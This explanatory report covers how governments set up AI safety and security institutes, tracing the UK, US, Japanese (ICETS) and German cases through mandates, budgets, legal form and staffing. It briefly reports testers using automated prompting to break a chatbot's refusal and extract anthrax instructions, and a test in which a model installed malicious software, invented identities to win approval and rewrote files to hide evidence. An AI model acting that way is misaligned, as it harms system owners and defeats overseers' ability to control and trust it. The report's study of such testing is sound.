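# Setting up and running a government-backed AI safety and security think tank

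## What a government-backed AI safety and security think tank is for

A government-backed think tank is a body, inside or outside a ministry, that gets most of its money from the state and does research and analysis to inform public decisions. Since 2023 a growing number of governments have set up such bodies for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), most of them called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. The United Kingdom's (UK AISI), which grew out of a government taskforce, opened in November 2023. The United States announced its own the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. The New York Times's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) also lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India and Singapore. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA, adds Germany, Brazil and Israel.

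These bodies are all meant to find out what AI systems can do and what could go wrong, and to tell ministers and officials in time to inform their decisions. Almost none of them can order a company to do anything.

### Analysts and testers

The staff of an analytical body read, interview people, build scenarios, compare options and write advice. Japan's Cabinet Office drew up a plan for such a body in 2023, provisionally called the "Think Tank on Safety and Security". It became ICETS, the institute for critical technology strategy that Japan announced in November 2026. *Developing critical technologies for safety and security* (2023), an article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), describes the intended work. Staff would draw mostly on open sources such as publications, databases and workshops, and learn the rest through embassies and contacts in other governments. They would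 rate each technology's maturity on the Technology Readiness Levels scale and assess how much Japan depends on other countries for it. They would then tailor their reports to different levels of policymaker. The article covers critical technologies in general, and the tasks it describes do not include testing AI models.

A technical institute tests advanced AI systems. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies three features shared by the British, American and Japanese institutes: they are part of government, they employ technical experts, and they focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than on AI policy at large. Testing is their central work, and the paper traces most of their other activities back to it. The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, reports having more than 100 technical staff.

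The two types overlap. Japan AISI has the name of a technical institute, but Araujo and colleagues report that it announced it would do no research and development of its own and would build on other institutes' evaluations. UK AISI also produces analysis. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes its first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, which used two years of test results to show where capabilities were heading and avoided recommending any policy. In practice, a founding government has to decide whether the body will run models itself, because that determines what it must spend on engineers and computing power and how much it will need from the companies.

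A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop a model from being misused or acting harmfully, such as training a chatbot to refuse questions about weapons. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation done before the developer releases the model.

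A New York Times reporter watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. This tested the chatbot's safeguards. To measure what a model can do without its safeguards, testers need a version with them reduced or removed. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently supply the American institute with such versions.

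### Safety and security

AI safety now usually refers to preventing harm from accidents, misuse, or loss of control, where people can no longer effectively constrain what a system does. Security refers to protecting the state and the public from hostile use. Misuse falls under both. For example, a chatbot that explains how to make anthrax has a safety defect, and it is also a security problem if the person asking intends to use the answer.

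Loss of control can also be a security problem. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a 2026 test in which Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had specifically instructed it to do so. A safety researcher would call this a control failure, but it would also be a cyberattack on the owner of the target computer.

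Official definitions of AI safety and security have not helped much. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of UK AISI, defined safety broadly enough to include every harm from AI, deliberate or accidental. It defined AI security as the protection of AI systems themselves from attack. But when the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, ministers used the word to refer to hostile uses of AI, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

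Observers disagree about whether that change broadened or narrowed the institute's mandate. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the mandate as broader. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, see it as narrower because the institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit. The founding paper supports Kore and Dhawan's view. It already covered both safety and security, and put AI's potential to help with cybercrime and weapons first among its testing priorities, so the new name added little to the mandate.

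The US government has renamed its AI safety institute twice, but the institute's work has changed less than its name. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as more or less the same as before. In late September 2026 a presidential order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order defines the new term, for now, as the same technologies. The centre was renamed to match. Its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from its host, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still describes it as industry's main contact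 in government for testing. Most writing about the centre still uses CAISI.

### How it differs from its neighbours

A regulator can forbid, fine or license. The UK founding paper states that the institute is not a regulator, that it will not declare any system "safe", and that it takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The European Union's AI Office is the main exception, because it both does the work of an institute and enforces the EU's AI law. Araujo and colleagues think most countries do better to keep the two roles separate, since a body without legal powers stays small, quick and out of political fights. They concede that rules might be technically sounder if the people who test the models also wrote them.

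A government-backed institute mainly employs its own researchers, whereas a research funder pays others to do research. An institute may also fund some outside work (UK AISI has more than £15 million for grants). Japan's planners considered giving their think tank a funding role but postponed it because setting up the organisation was more urgent.

The institutes differ from intelligence agencies, which collect secrets and report to a restricted audience. The institutes mostly study models that developers have given them and sources that anyone can read, and they are supposed to publish much of what they learn. They still work closely with intelligence agencies, and CAISI's agreements with companies allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from other parts of government taking part.

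A private think tank or testing firm may do very similar research. It chooses its own subjects, or its donors and clients do, and it has no special right to official information. It also depends on AI companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models. A state body may depend on that goodwill too, and how much it does is one of the harder questions in the case for having one.

### The case for a public body

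The case for a government-backed institute is that AI developers know more about their systems than governments do. In 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and the UK government observed that nobody outside could verify the results. A ministry that relies on such evaluations writes rules for a technology it knows mostly from what developers tell it. The UK institute's founding paper sets its mission as minimising "surprise" from rapid advances in AI. This aim is modest and probably right for a body with no power to block the development or release of AI systems.

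Developers also have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created UK AISI, told The New York Times. The newspaper reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which gives him some support. But this shows only that someone other than the developer should test the models, not that it must be the state. A university or a specialist firm could do it, and several firms do.

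This becomes an argument for public provision because of the terms on which private evaluators work. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), points out that the large AI companies can limit these evaluators' access or do without their evaluations altogether. A government negotiates from a stronger position. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate with state institutes partly because they expect tougher measures if they refuse. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), UK AISI has had more access than any other independent body.

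That advantage is smaller than it looks, because the British agreements are also voluntary. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked two American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that testing of the latest generation was under way, and that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any arrangement is.

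The strongest argument for government backing is that some of the work depends on secret information. To judge whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to know which details matter, and governments keep that knowledge classified. The tester can't simply publish the results, either. CEPA likewise points out that the institutes have national security information that AI developers lack. No university or private firm could do this work without becoming, in effect, part of the government.

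The founding paper adds that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI companies can tell each other about dangers they discover. A public body can receive this information from each company and pass on what the others need.

### The case against

Critics of the British institute argued at the start that it would duplicate work the companies were already doing. By 2026 the companies were also promoting outside evaluators, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press, "what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?" Institutes can also duplicate one another. Araujo and colleagues expect diminishing returns as more countries set up bodies that run the same general tests, and CEPA warns of companies facing a patchwork of national test regimes. Specialisation partly solves both problems, and a second test by someone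 with no stake in the product is worth having even when it repeats the first. The duplication objection is strongest against a small country that plans a general-purpose testing laboratory, and much weaker against testing that needs classified knowledge.

Capture is a worse danger, and it can come from companies or from governments. An institute that depends on companies for voluntary access has a reason not to annoy them, and *Signals in the Noise* links that closeness to less willingness to enforce. Kore and Dhawan report a related suspicion that governments may use institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation, which an institute can help them do even when its findings are honest.

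Pressure can also come from the government itself. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or mute findings to suit the tech industry, although others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The government had hired and fired one director within days that April, and the centre had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, however, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on draft guidance about "uplift", the extra ability an AI system gives its user. In a milder case from Britain, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in UK AISI's mandate within 15 months.

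The simplest objection to a government-backed think tank is its cost. UK AISI has £66 million a year and CAISI $10 million, money that could go to universities or existing regulators. Yet the American experience suggests that spending too little is the greater risk. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that the companies have for rigorous testing (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). A body too small to examine what the companies build costs less, but it may do little more than give the impression that somebody is checking.

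On balance, the case for some public capacity is strong where the evidence is secret or private testers can be shut out. It is weaker for general research that others would do anyway, and public capacity does not guarantee independence in either case.

### What such bodies are expected to provide

Lists of functions vary. The UK founding paper has evaluation, research and information exchange, while Araujo and colleagues have research, standards and cooperation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries, looks among other things for a published method of assessing risk, a public research report since 2024 and participation in joint international evaluations. Together with the Japanese plan, these come to six functions:

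- Surveys and monitoring: following new capabilities, technologies and threats, and reporting where they are heading.
- Testing: evaluating models and their safeguards, before release where possible and again afterwards.
- Research: improving the tests and looking for ways to make AI systems safer.
- Guidance: writing methods and technical recommendations that companies can use and that standards organisations can take up.
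- Advice: explaining to ministers, officials and regulators what the evidence means for a decision in front of them.
- International contact: sharing findings with other countries' institutes and running joint tests.

Few bodies do all six. UK AISI, for example, at first left standard-setting to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI.

A government that wants such a body has to prepare it, set its mandate, choose its legal form and budget, hire staff and obtain access to models before full-scale research and advice can begin. After some years, parliament, auditors and the press will want to judge the results. Early choices limit later ones. For example, a mandate that includes weapons-related testing requires staff with security clearance, and the legal form may determine whether the body can pay enough to hire them. Governments do not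 always follow this order. Britain assembled a research team in a temporary taskforce and turned it into a permanent institute seven months after announcing the taskforce, while Japan spent five years preparing ICETS.

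## Doing the preparatory work: studies, trial projects and a basic design

Japan published unusually detailed papers on the preparation of its think tank, ICETS (the Institute for Critical and Emerging Technology Strategy). They show how such preparation works and where it can stall. ICETS covers AI as one of several critical technologies and is separate from Japan AISI, but its planners faced the same questions as the founders of an AI institute: which decisions the body should inform, how it would keep secrets, who would work there and who would pay. Dates below follow the Japanese fiscal year, which runs from April to March.

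### Establishing the need

In January 2020 the government's innovation strategy council called for wider use of science and technology against threats to the country and its people. To do that, officials first had to know which threats and technologies mattered. In March 2020 an expert council on "safety and security" set up a seven-member working group, which met four times in private. The expert council's *Report on the Think-Tank Function Needed for Safety and Security* appeared in April 2021.

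The council found that Japan had plenty of specialised research bodies but no government think tank devoted to safety and security. Officials change posts too often to build deep expertise, and researchers at national laboratories tend to know one narrow field. The council therefore wanted a standing group of specialists outside the ministries. The ministries would pose questions, and the specialists would analyse them and send back advice for the ministries to act on. The council wanted ministries involved from the start, partly so that they would be readier to use the advice.

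The council looked at four American organisations as models. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had at most 50 members and spent $3.7 million, but could call on about 300 outside experts. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, had about 1,950 staff and an income of $393 million, about 80% of it from the federal government. The National Academy of Sciences had no research staff of its own and formed a committee whenever somebody commissioned a study. The American Association for the Advancement of Science got most of its income from publications, grants and membership fees.

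The council also described the strategy centres of two Japanese agencies, JST and the energy and industrial technology agency NEDO, which had about 70 and 80 staff respectively. These and other bodies already collected a great deal of technical information, so the council wanted the new body to be a hub for it as well as do its own analysis.

The survey was useful on size and income but narrow. It covered only the United States and Japan, and its comparison of the American bodies left out how they protect secret information, which later became one of the main design problems. The council did notice an important difference in staffing. American think tanks employ many people who have held government office and may hold it again, and Japan had no comparable pool of people.

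The council warned that comparable organisations had taken a decade or more to accumulate knowledge, train people and learn from their mistakes. Its timetable was much shorter. The think-tank function would start in fiscal 2021, run as a trial through fiscal 2022 and become an organisation around fiscal 2023. The Cabinet Office's *The Safety and Security Think Tank in the Government's Basic Policies* records that the Cabinet had already put those dates into its science and technology plan of March 2021.

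### Trial projects and their budgets

The trial was based on a sound idea, that doing some of the work before creating an organisation would help show what the organisation should look like. The Cabinet Office began in fiscal 2020 with a small contract on matching security needs with promising technologies in cyberspace and biology. For the main trial it hired the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies (GRIPS), a university in Tokyo, to analyse technologies, build contacts and work out how to find and train staff.

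The Cabinet Office's *Administrative Project Review Sheet for Fiscal 2023* shows that GRIPS, the only bidder, received 286.4 million yen in fiscal 2022 and passed 102 million yen of it to four subcontractors: RAND, MITRE (an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government), Orbis Operations and the data company Astamuse. More than a third of the trial's spending that year therefore paid for other organisations' analysis. Subcontracting is a quick way to get reports, but it leaves the future think tank with less expertise of its own.

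The project is sometimes criticised for its low rates of spending, which appear in the same sheet. Those rates are for fiscal 2020–22, before the capability-building contracts began. The fiscal 2024 figure comes from the Cabinet Office's *Policy for the Think-Tank Capability-Building Project* (2024).

| Fiscal year | Stage | Budget, million yen | Spent, million yen | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
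| 2020 | First matching study | 28.6 | 10.8 | 38% |
| 2021 | Trial | 300 | 176.8 | 59% |
| 2022 | Trial | 352 | 286.4 | 81% |
| 2023 | Capability building | 171 | not reported in the sheet | |
| 2024 | Capability building | 350 (planned) | not reported in the sheet | |

Over the first three years, the Cabinet Office spent 474 million yen of a 681 million yen budget, or about 70%. This suggests that more money would not have made the early work go faster. The underspending alone doesn't show that the trial failed, because new projects often underspend and the share spent rose each year.

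The budget then halved in fiscal 2023, when serious preparation was supposed to start. For fiscal 2024, the Cabinet Office requested 505 million yen and based its plans on 350 million.

The trial's results are harder to judge. The review sheet measured success by the number of research projects started on technologies that the matching exercise had identified, and none had started by the end of fiscal 2022. Officials expected the first, on cloud computing, to start in the summer of 2023. The number of projects was an odd measure of a think tank's success, because a ministry can make good use of advice without starting a research project, and may start one for reasons unrelated to the advice.

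Cabinet Office officials wrote in the sheet that talks with the other bodies involved, drawing on the trial's results, had revealed a need for more study and coordination before they could settle a concrete plan. They gave no further detail. In November 2022, with the founding due in just over a year, they convened a new panel to work out the basic design.

### The basic design of April 2023

The panel worked quickly. It began with GRIPS's account of the trial, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the *First Preparatory Panel on the Safety and Security Think Tank* (2022). Within a month officials had an interim summary, *Towards the Launch of the Safety and Security Think Tank* (2022), which listed the body's missions and separated the functions needed at launch from those that could wait. In February the panel heard from Japan's space agency about protecting sensitive work, according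 to the minutes of the *Third Preparatory Panel* (2023). The final document, the Cabinet Office's *Basic Design of the Think Tank on Safety and Security* (2023), followed on 7 April.

The planners gave the body three initial missions:

- Build the capacity to advise on the K Program, Japan's fund for developing technologies important to economic security, and to take on government studies under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022.
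- Develop new methods of analysis and train people on the job.
- Build a research network with organisations in Japan and abroad.

The K Program gave the think tank a specific customer. In 2022 the Cabinet wanted to raise the program's fund quickly to about 500 billion yen, and someone had to help decide which technologies the fund should support. Many proposals for AI institutes have no decision this definite for their first reports to inform.

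#### What to do first

The planners split the work into two stages. At launch, staff would rely on public sources and personal contacts, rate technologies and match needs with possible solutions. The second stage would add unpublished information from governments, cooperation with embassies and closed discussions with foreign partners. It would also add scenario analysis, data science, degree programmes and closer links with foreign public think tanks.

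This order takes account of foreign governments' unwillingness to share sensitive information with an organisation that has no track record. The planners postponed both the funding role and support for start-ups, and left open whether the body should ever take on either. They insisted on having an administrative department from the beginning, which researchers can easily forget when they write the plan.

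The think tank was meant to do its own analysis. Outside partners could supply information and specialist help, but the think tank's own staff had to be able to interpret the information. If a contractor does the analysis, the permanent staff can't easily answer a minister's next question or adapt the work when the facts change.

#### Keeping secrets without disappearing

The officials considered three ways to impose secrecy. The think tank could put confidentiality clauses in employment contracts. Alternatively, the law could impose a duty, backed by penalties, either on people doing particular government studies or on everybody in the think tank. They chose a legal duty for everybody because the think tank would need closed exchanges with foreign governments and public think tanks.

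The Cabinet Office's draft *On the Basic Design of the Safety and Security Think Tank* (2023), from three weeks earlier, explains more clearly that foreign partners judge the organisation as well as the person they are talking to. Officials had considered collecting the information themselves or having the state vouch for selected employees, but settled on an organisation with a public character of its own.

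Too much secrecy would also be a problem, because academics need publications for their careers and experts share more with people who give something back. The planners therefore asked for a written disclosure policy separating what the body should publish from what it must protect. They also wanted the body to rehearse its answers to freedom-of-information requests before any arrived.

#### Legal form, staff and money

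The planners set four conditions for the legal form. The organisation had to have a public character, freedom to set its own pay and hiring rules, a governance structure that let the government influence its direction, and permission to do its own projects and take outside clients. They concluded that Japan should create the corporation by law, but did not choose among several existing types of corporation. The earlier draft had still allowed for a unit inside government.

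The planners hoped to offer researchers contracts of three to five years and to make time at the think tank useful for a later career in universities, industry or government. But they did not set a headcount or a salary scale. This was the biggest gap in the design, because the think tank's success depended on people who were in short supply.

Funding would come in two tiers. One lead ministry would pay for the organisation itself, basic analysis, training and new methods. Any ministry that wanted a particular study would pay for it separately. The planners took the idea from the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development, which already received money from several ministries. A steady core budget lets staff follow a subject even when nobody is asking about it, while paid commissions indicate what ministries want. The planners saw a risk that several budget lines would make the work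 rigid, and asked the ministries to agree on a joint medium- to long-term plan.

Under the handover plans, the think tank would receive intellectual property from the trial and capability-building projects, along with the contacts the contractors had made. Officials would maintain relations with foreign think tanks until then. However, the published design did not say who would be responsible for the transfer.

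### Building capability from fiscal 2023

The Cabinet Office set up a preparation office and, in October 2023, a management board of outside experts to follow progress and give advice. Its notice *On Convening the Management Board* (2023) explains that the contracts that followed were meant to establish methods of analysis, train people and build networks while the legal preparations went on.

The first year's work, on cybersecurity and food security, went to Keio University, Chuo University and the audit firm KPMG AZSA. Board members thought this too narrow. At their first meeting, one suggested starting from a wider field that included AI, quantum computing and space, even if the final choice turned out to be the same. The Cabinet Office's minutes of that meeting, *Management Board (First Meeting)* (2023), also record concern about staff and the purpose of the exercise. Existing bodies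 already produced good technical surveys, and one member wanted the new organisation to make clear what it would use such surveys to decide. Another argued that the government should first work out what decisions it was going to make.

Three months later the contractors reported back. The minutes of the *Management Board (Fourth Meeting)* (2024) show that the board praised the order of their technology assessments but found much to correct. The survey of domestic needs had covered consumers too much and the state too little. Some of the foreign think tanks under study had little to do with technology or economic security, and public sources were not enough to find out how those think tanks guard information. Members accepted that the short contract period explained some of these problems, but they again asked the government to name the policies that the research was supposed to inform.

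This question was still open in March 2024, three years after the needs study, and that matters more than any fault in the surveys. The 2021 council had shown that ministries lacked a certain kind of analysis, but not which ministry would use which report. The K Program was a partial answer, but the first contracts did not focus on it.

For fiscal 2024 the Cabinet Office widened the range of subjects and brought in Boston Consulting Group and JST's strategy centre, while KPMG AZSA continued. It planned for the contractors to work as a consortium and narrow a long list of technologies to a short list with policy options. In July a board member warned against merely running the contracts for another year and asked how the results would shape the new organisation. The minutes of the *Management Board (Fifth Meeting)* (2024) record little else because the rest of the meeting was closed. The next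 meeting, the last before the Cabinet Office invited bids to found the institute, also had a closed item.

#### Sending people abroad

The Institute for Future Engineering, a Tokyo research foundation, did much of the preparation for founding the think tank. In fiscal 2024 it received 67.9 million yen to run an exchange programme with foreign think tanks, organise a meeting of people with experience in them and recommend a legal form for the new organisation. Its *Statement of Commissioned Expenditure* (2025) lists these tasks.

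That year's trainees were to go to RAND. The Cabinet Office published a second call for applicants in October, *Overseas Think Tank Training Programme: Call for Applicants* (2024), which suggests that the first had left places open. In fiscal 2025 it added the Hudson Institute, a policy think tank in Washington. Each host would take at most two people for about eight weeks. The Cabinet Office's call for that year's *Overseas Think Tank Training Programme* (2025) gives the conditions:

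- Applicants needed Japanese nationality, fluent English and a record in their field, and had to be born on or after 2 April 1980.
- They chose their own research subject and worked on it under a mentor at the host institution.
- The programme paid for travel and accommodation, a daily allowance of 10,000 yen and a research fee of up to 900,000 yen.
- Afterwards they had to write a report and present their results.

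Applicants also had to show that they intended to use what they learned for the future institute or in related policy work, but they did not have to promise to join it. That probably encouraged more people to apply, since the institute did not yet exist and could not offer anyone a job. But four people a year, none of them obliged to return, could fill only a small share of the more than one hundred jobs that the founders later expected the institute to have.

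The year before, the board had also said that the Cabinet Office should send young analysts if the purpose was training, but somebody more experienced if it was to study how foreign think tanks work. The 2025 programme was clearly meant for training, so the planners needed another way to learn about security rules and management.

### From the design to ICETS

On 30 June 2025 the Cabinet Office opened a competition for *Establishing and Managing the Think Tank on Safety and Security* (2025). Bids were due on 18 August, applicants presented on 27 August, and the decision came on 5 December. The Cabinet Office's *Institute for Critical Technology Strategy* (2025) gives this timetable and describes the future institute as a leading candidate for research under the Economic Security Promotion Act.

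The winning consortium consisted of the Institute for Future Engineering, the Institute of Science Tokyo and Hokkaido University. The Cabinet Office's summary of the consortium's bid, *Institution Selected for the Institute for Critical Technology Strategy* (2025), gives a target of more than 100 staff by fiscal 2029, including people who also work elsewhere. The consortium planned generous pay and joint appointments with other employers. The state would provide the money at first, and commissions from other ministries, work for industry and donations would follow.

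The winners already had ties to the project. The Institute for Future Engineering had received the contract to recommend a legal form, and one of its advisers sat on both the 2020 working group and the management board. A senior manager of the Institute of Science Tokyo was also on the board. These ties are not evidence of favouritism, because the board's job was to follow progress and advise, while the Cabinet Office ran the competition. In a small field, people who know enough to advise on a new body will often work for organisations that could run it. A government in this position should publish who withdrew from which discussions.

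ICETS applied for registration on 27 October 2026, and the Cabinet Office announced its founding on 17 November. Its chairman is Hiroyuki Ogawa, who also chairs the construction equipment maker Komatsu. Jiji Press's *Japan Establishes Think Tank on Advanced Tech* (2026) reports that ICETS begins with a staff of ten.

#### Why it was late

ICETS's target was fiscal 2023, which ended in March 2024, so it missed the target by about two years and seven months. The official explanation from 2023, that the plan needed more study and coordination, accounts for only part of the delay. The basic design was finished at the start of the target year. The Cabinet Office then spent two fiscal years on further contracts before it looked for someone to found the institute.

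The choice of legal form probably also added to the delay. The planners chose a corporation created by law when the deadline was less than a year away, though they knew it would take longer to establish than one that only needs registration. A year later, in fiscal 2024, the Cabinet Office was paying for advice on the legal form again. Because of the delay, the K Program had to choose technologies during those years without the body that was supposed to advise it.

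#### Why the legal form changed

The legal form changed twice. The April 2023 design called for a corporation created by law. The consortium's 2025 bid proposed a general incorporated foundation, which might later become a public-interest corporation. ICETS opened as a general incorporated association. In Japanese law, a foundation is built around assets and an association around members, but both are private corporations that can be set up without a special law.

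The Cabinet Office's announcement gives no reason for choosing a private corporation, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Cabinet Office's Critical-Technology Think Tank ICETS Established* (2026), the fullest press account of the founding. The most likely reason is speed, though a private corporation also makes flexible pay easier, which was one of the planners' four conditions. Neither advantage explains the later change from foundation to association.

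The change weakens the protection of secrets. The planners had wanted everyone in the organisation to have a legal duty of secrecy, which a law creating the corporation could have imposed. As a private association, ICETS has to rely on narrower rules in the Economic Security Promotion Act, which forbids the officers and employees of a body that takes on studies under the Act to reveal secrets they learn in that work. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes ICETS as a candidate for such studies, so this protection applies only if the government commissions them from ICETS. For other secrets, ICETS can use contracts and technical security. This is close to the arrangement the planners rejected in 2023 because they doubted it would satisfy foreign partners.

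The government now exerts its influence through a steering board, where it sits with the consortium and the institute. The board discusses candidates for director, and the consortium appoints one. Whether this gives ministries enough influence, or too much, will depend on how they use it. But the government owes the public an explanation for giving up two things it had treated as necessary in its own design, a corporation created by law and a general duty of secrecy.

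### A second think tank at RIETI

While ICETS was still looking for a founder, the government began planning another body for economic security as a whole. Jiji Press's *Japan to Set Up 4-Div. Economic Security Think Tank* (2025) reported that this body was due to open in spring 2027 and would have up to 50 staff and four divisions, for information analysis, supply chains, technology management and risk assessment.

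In January 2026 an expert council on economic security law recommended placing the planned think tank inside the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), an existing public research agency. The council's *Outline of Recommendations on Revising the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026) proposed amending that act to give the think tank a legal basis.

The council explained that ministries struggle to hire specialists when they do research themselves, and that when they contract it out they struggle to keep up a continuous discussion between researchers and the officials who make policy. So it wanted an agency that could run its own affairs and still respond to government requests, under the overall direction of the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates Japan's security policy. RIETI also had experience in related subjects and contacts in industry and universities.

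Much of this criticism of contracting out applies to the preparation of ICETS. For several years universities and consulting firms wrote the studies, while the board kept asking which policies they were meant to inform. The RIETI plan also offers a way to avoid the legal problem that delayed ICETS. An existing public agency can take on a new function with a firm legal basis, without first creating a corporation.

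Two separate bodies will be hard to justify for long, because both are supposed to follow advanced technologies and both need the same rare people who understand technology, economics and security. The council recommended that they start separately and merge later to make the best use of staff and money. If the government accepts that advice, ICETS should choose data systems, contracts and pay rules that would still work after a merger. Changing them after it has hired a hundred people would be much more expensive.

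### A checklist of preparatory products

Japan's planners produced most of the documents that a new institute needs, but some came late and others left out the hardest question. The right-hand column lists warning signs to look for before the founding date. A body that will test AI models should produce a complete evaluation of at least one model as its trial output, including a report to the officials who might use it.

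| Product | What it should settle | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Needs study | Which decisions lack evidence, and which officials will use the answers | Ministries agree that the body is important but can't name the first report they want from it |
| Survey of foreign bodies | How similar organisations hire, earn money, protect secrets and reach ministers | The survey lists famous institutions and their budgets, but nobody has asked their staff how they work |
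| Trial output | Whether the method works and whether anybody uses the result | Contractors have delivered their reports, and no official can describe a decision that drew on them |
| Basic design | Missions, functions at launch, legal form, governance, secrecy and funding | Officials are still commissioning advice on the legal form after they have announced it |
| Staffing plan | How many people to hire each year, with which skills, on what pay and from where | There is a target for the final year but no list of posts for the first |
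| Handover plan | Who will transfer data, rights, methods and contacts, and when | Contractors change from year to year, and each one starts by building its own network |

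## Deciding which risks and tasks belong in the mandate

Japan's planners spent years without settling which decisions their think tank should inform. A government has to settle this in the mandate, so that staff know what to work on and ministries and AI companies know what to expect from the body. It has to decide whether the body will study only the gravest threats from frontier models or also cover effects on work, privacy and public services. It also has to decide whether the body will only do research or also enforce rules, and whether it will run its own tests or mainly draw on other people's.

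Germany faced all of these choices in 2026. Its National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided on 8 June to create an AI security institute, usually abbreviated DE-AISI.

### Mythos and the German decision

Germany had endorsed an international statement in Seoul in May 2024 supporting such institutes, but took more than two years to act on it. The question became urgent when Anthropic's Claude Mythos found security holes in widely used software, some of them decades old. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

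Germany's AI security institute gained wider attention during a public debate over whether attackers could use the AI model Mythos against the country's financial system, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026). The government couldn't check this itself because it initially had no access to the model, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reported in June. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* says that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release.

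Germany's National Security Council approved an AI Safety Institute with a fairly narrow mandate. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* lists three tasks: analysing the capabilities and risks of modern AI models, cooperating with similar bodies abroad, and developing common standards with international partners. The goal was to assess what advanced models mean for Germany's cybersecurity.

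By the time the institute launched on 31 August as AISI Deutschland, its official description had grown. The interior and digital ministries now wanted it to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks and to strengthen the country's resilience, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, add that it is supposed to pass security findings on to business and civil society, and that a second phase will widen the subjects it covers, though they don't say how far. On 2 November Merz told the government's digital summit that security and trust give Germany a considerable advantage as a business location, and that this was why the government had created the institute, according to Presse Augsburg's *Digitalgipfel*.

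Within five months, the stated purpose had widened from cybersecurity to economic advantage. Every ministry with an AI project can use the word "opportunities", however harmless it looks in a press release, to claim the institute's staff.

### Frontier threats or wider effects

The most detailed case for a narrow mandate comes from the digital industry association Bitkom. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) proposes that the institute study only the capabilities, safeguards and effects of frontier models, and only where they affect national security and sovereignty. It names four risks:

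- offensive cyber capabilities
- misuse to develop weapons of mass destruction
- loss of control
- mass manipulation

The association wants to exclude employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics, arguing that other public bodies are responsible for them. It also wants to exclude AI competitiveness and building data centres, which its own members might be expected to favour. It calls this "mission discipline" and says the aim is to resist political capture and protect the institute's technical reputation.

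Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a wider remit. According to Wählisch, the institute would also study ethics, privacy and human oversight of AI systems, and how employers, hospitals, the police and other public bodies use them. DFKI researchers worked on a concept for a German institute with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the CISPA security research centre. One of them, Kevin Baum, told CERTAIN that Germany should build "a roof with interfaces" that connects standards bodies, AI developers, German industry, researchers and the authorities, rather than simply another centre.

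A wide remit has the advantage of covering harms that people already encounter. An unfair hiring system, for example, can affect thousands of applicants without threatening national security. But each new subject needs its own specialists, because someone who can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack won't necessarily know how to detect discrimination in a benefits office. If the budget doesn't grow with the number of subjects, the institute will do many things badly.

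A narrow remit lets a small team become good at something that few other public bodies can do, but it risks leaving out dangers that don't fit the definition. Pralle and colleagues give the example of models trained on genomes, which are much more specialised than a chatbot but could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They recommend including such models, whatever their architecture and whether or not they are proprietary, but warn that defining "frontier" too widely would overstretch the institute. Defining the mandate by the harm to be prevented avoids much of this problem, because it then covers any model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon.

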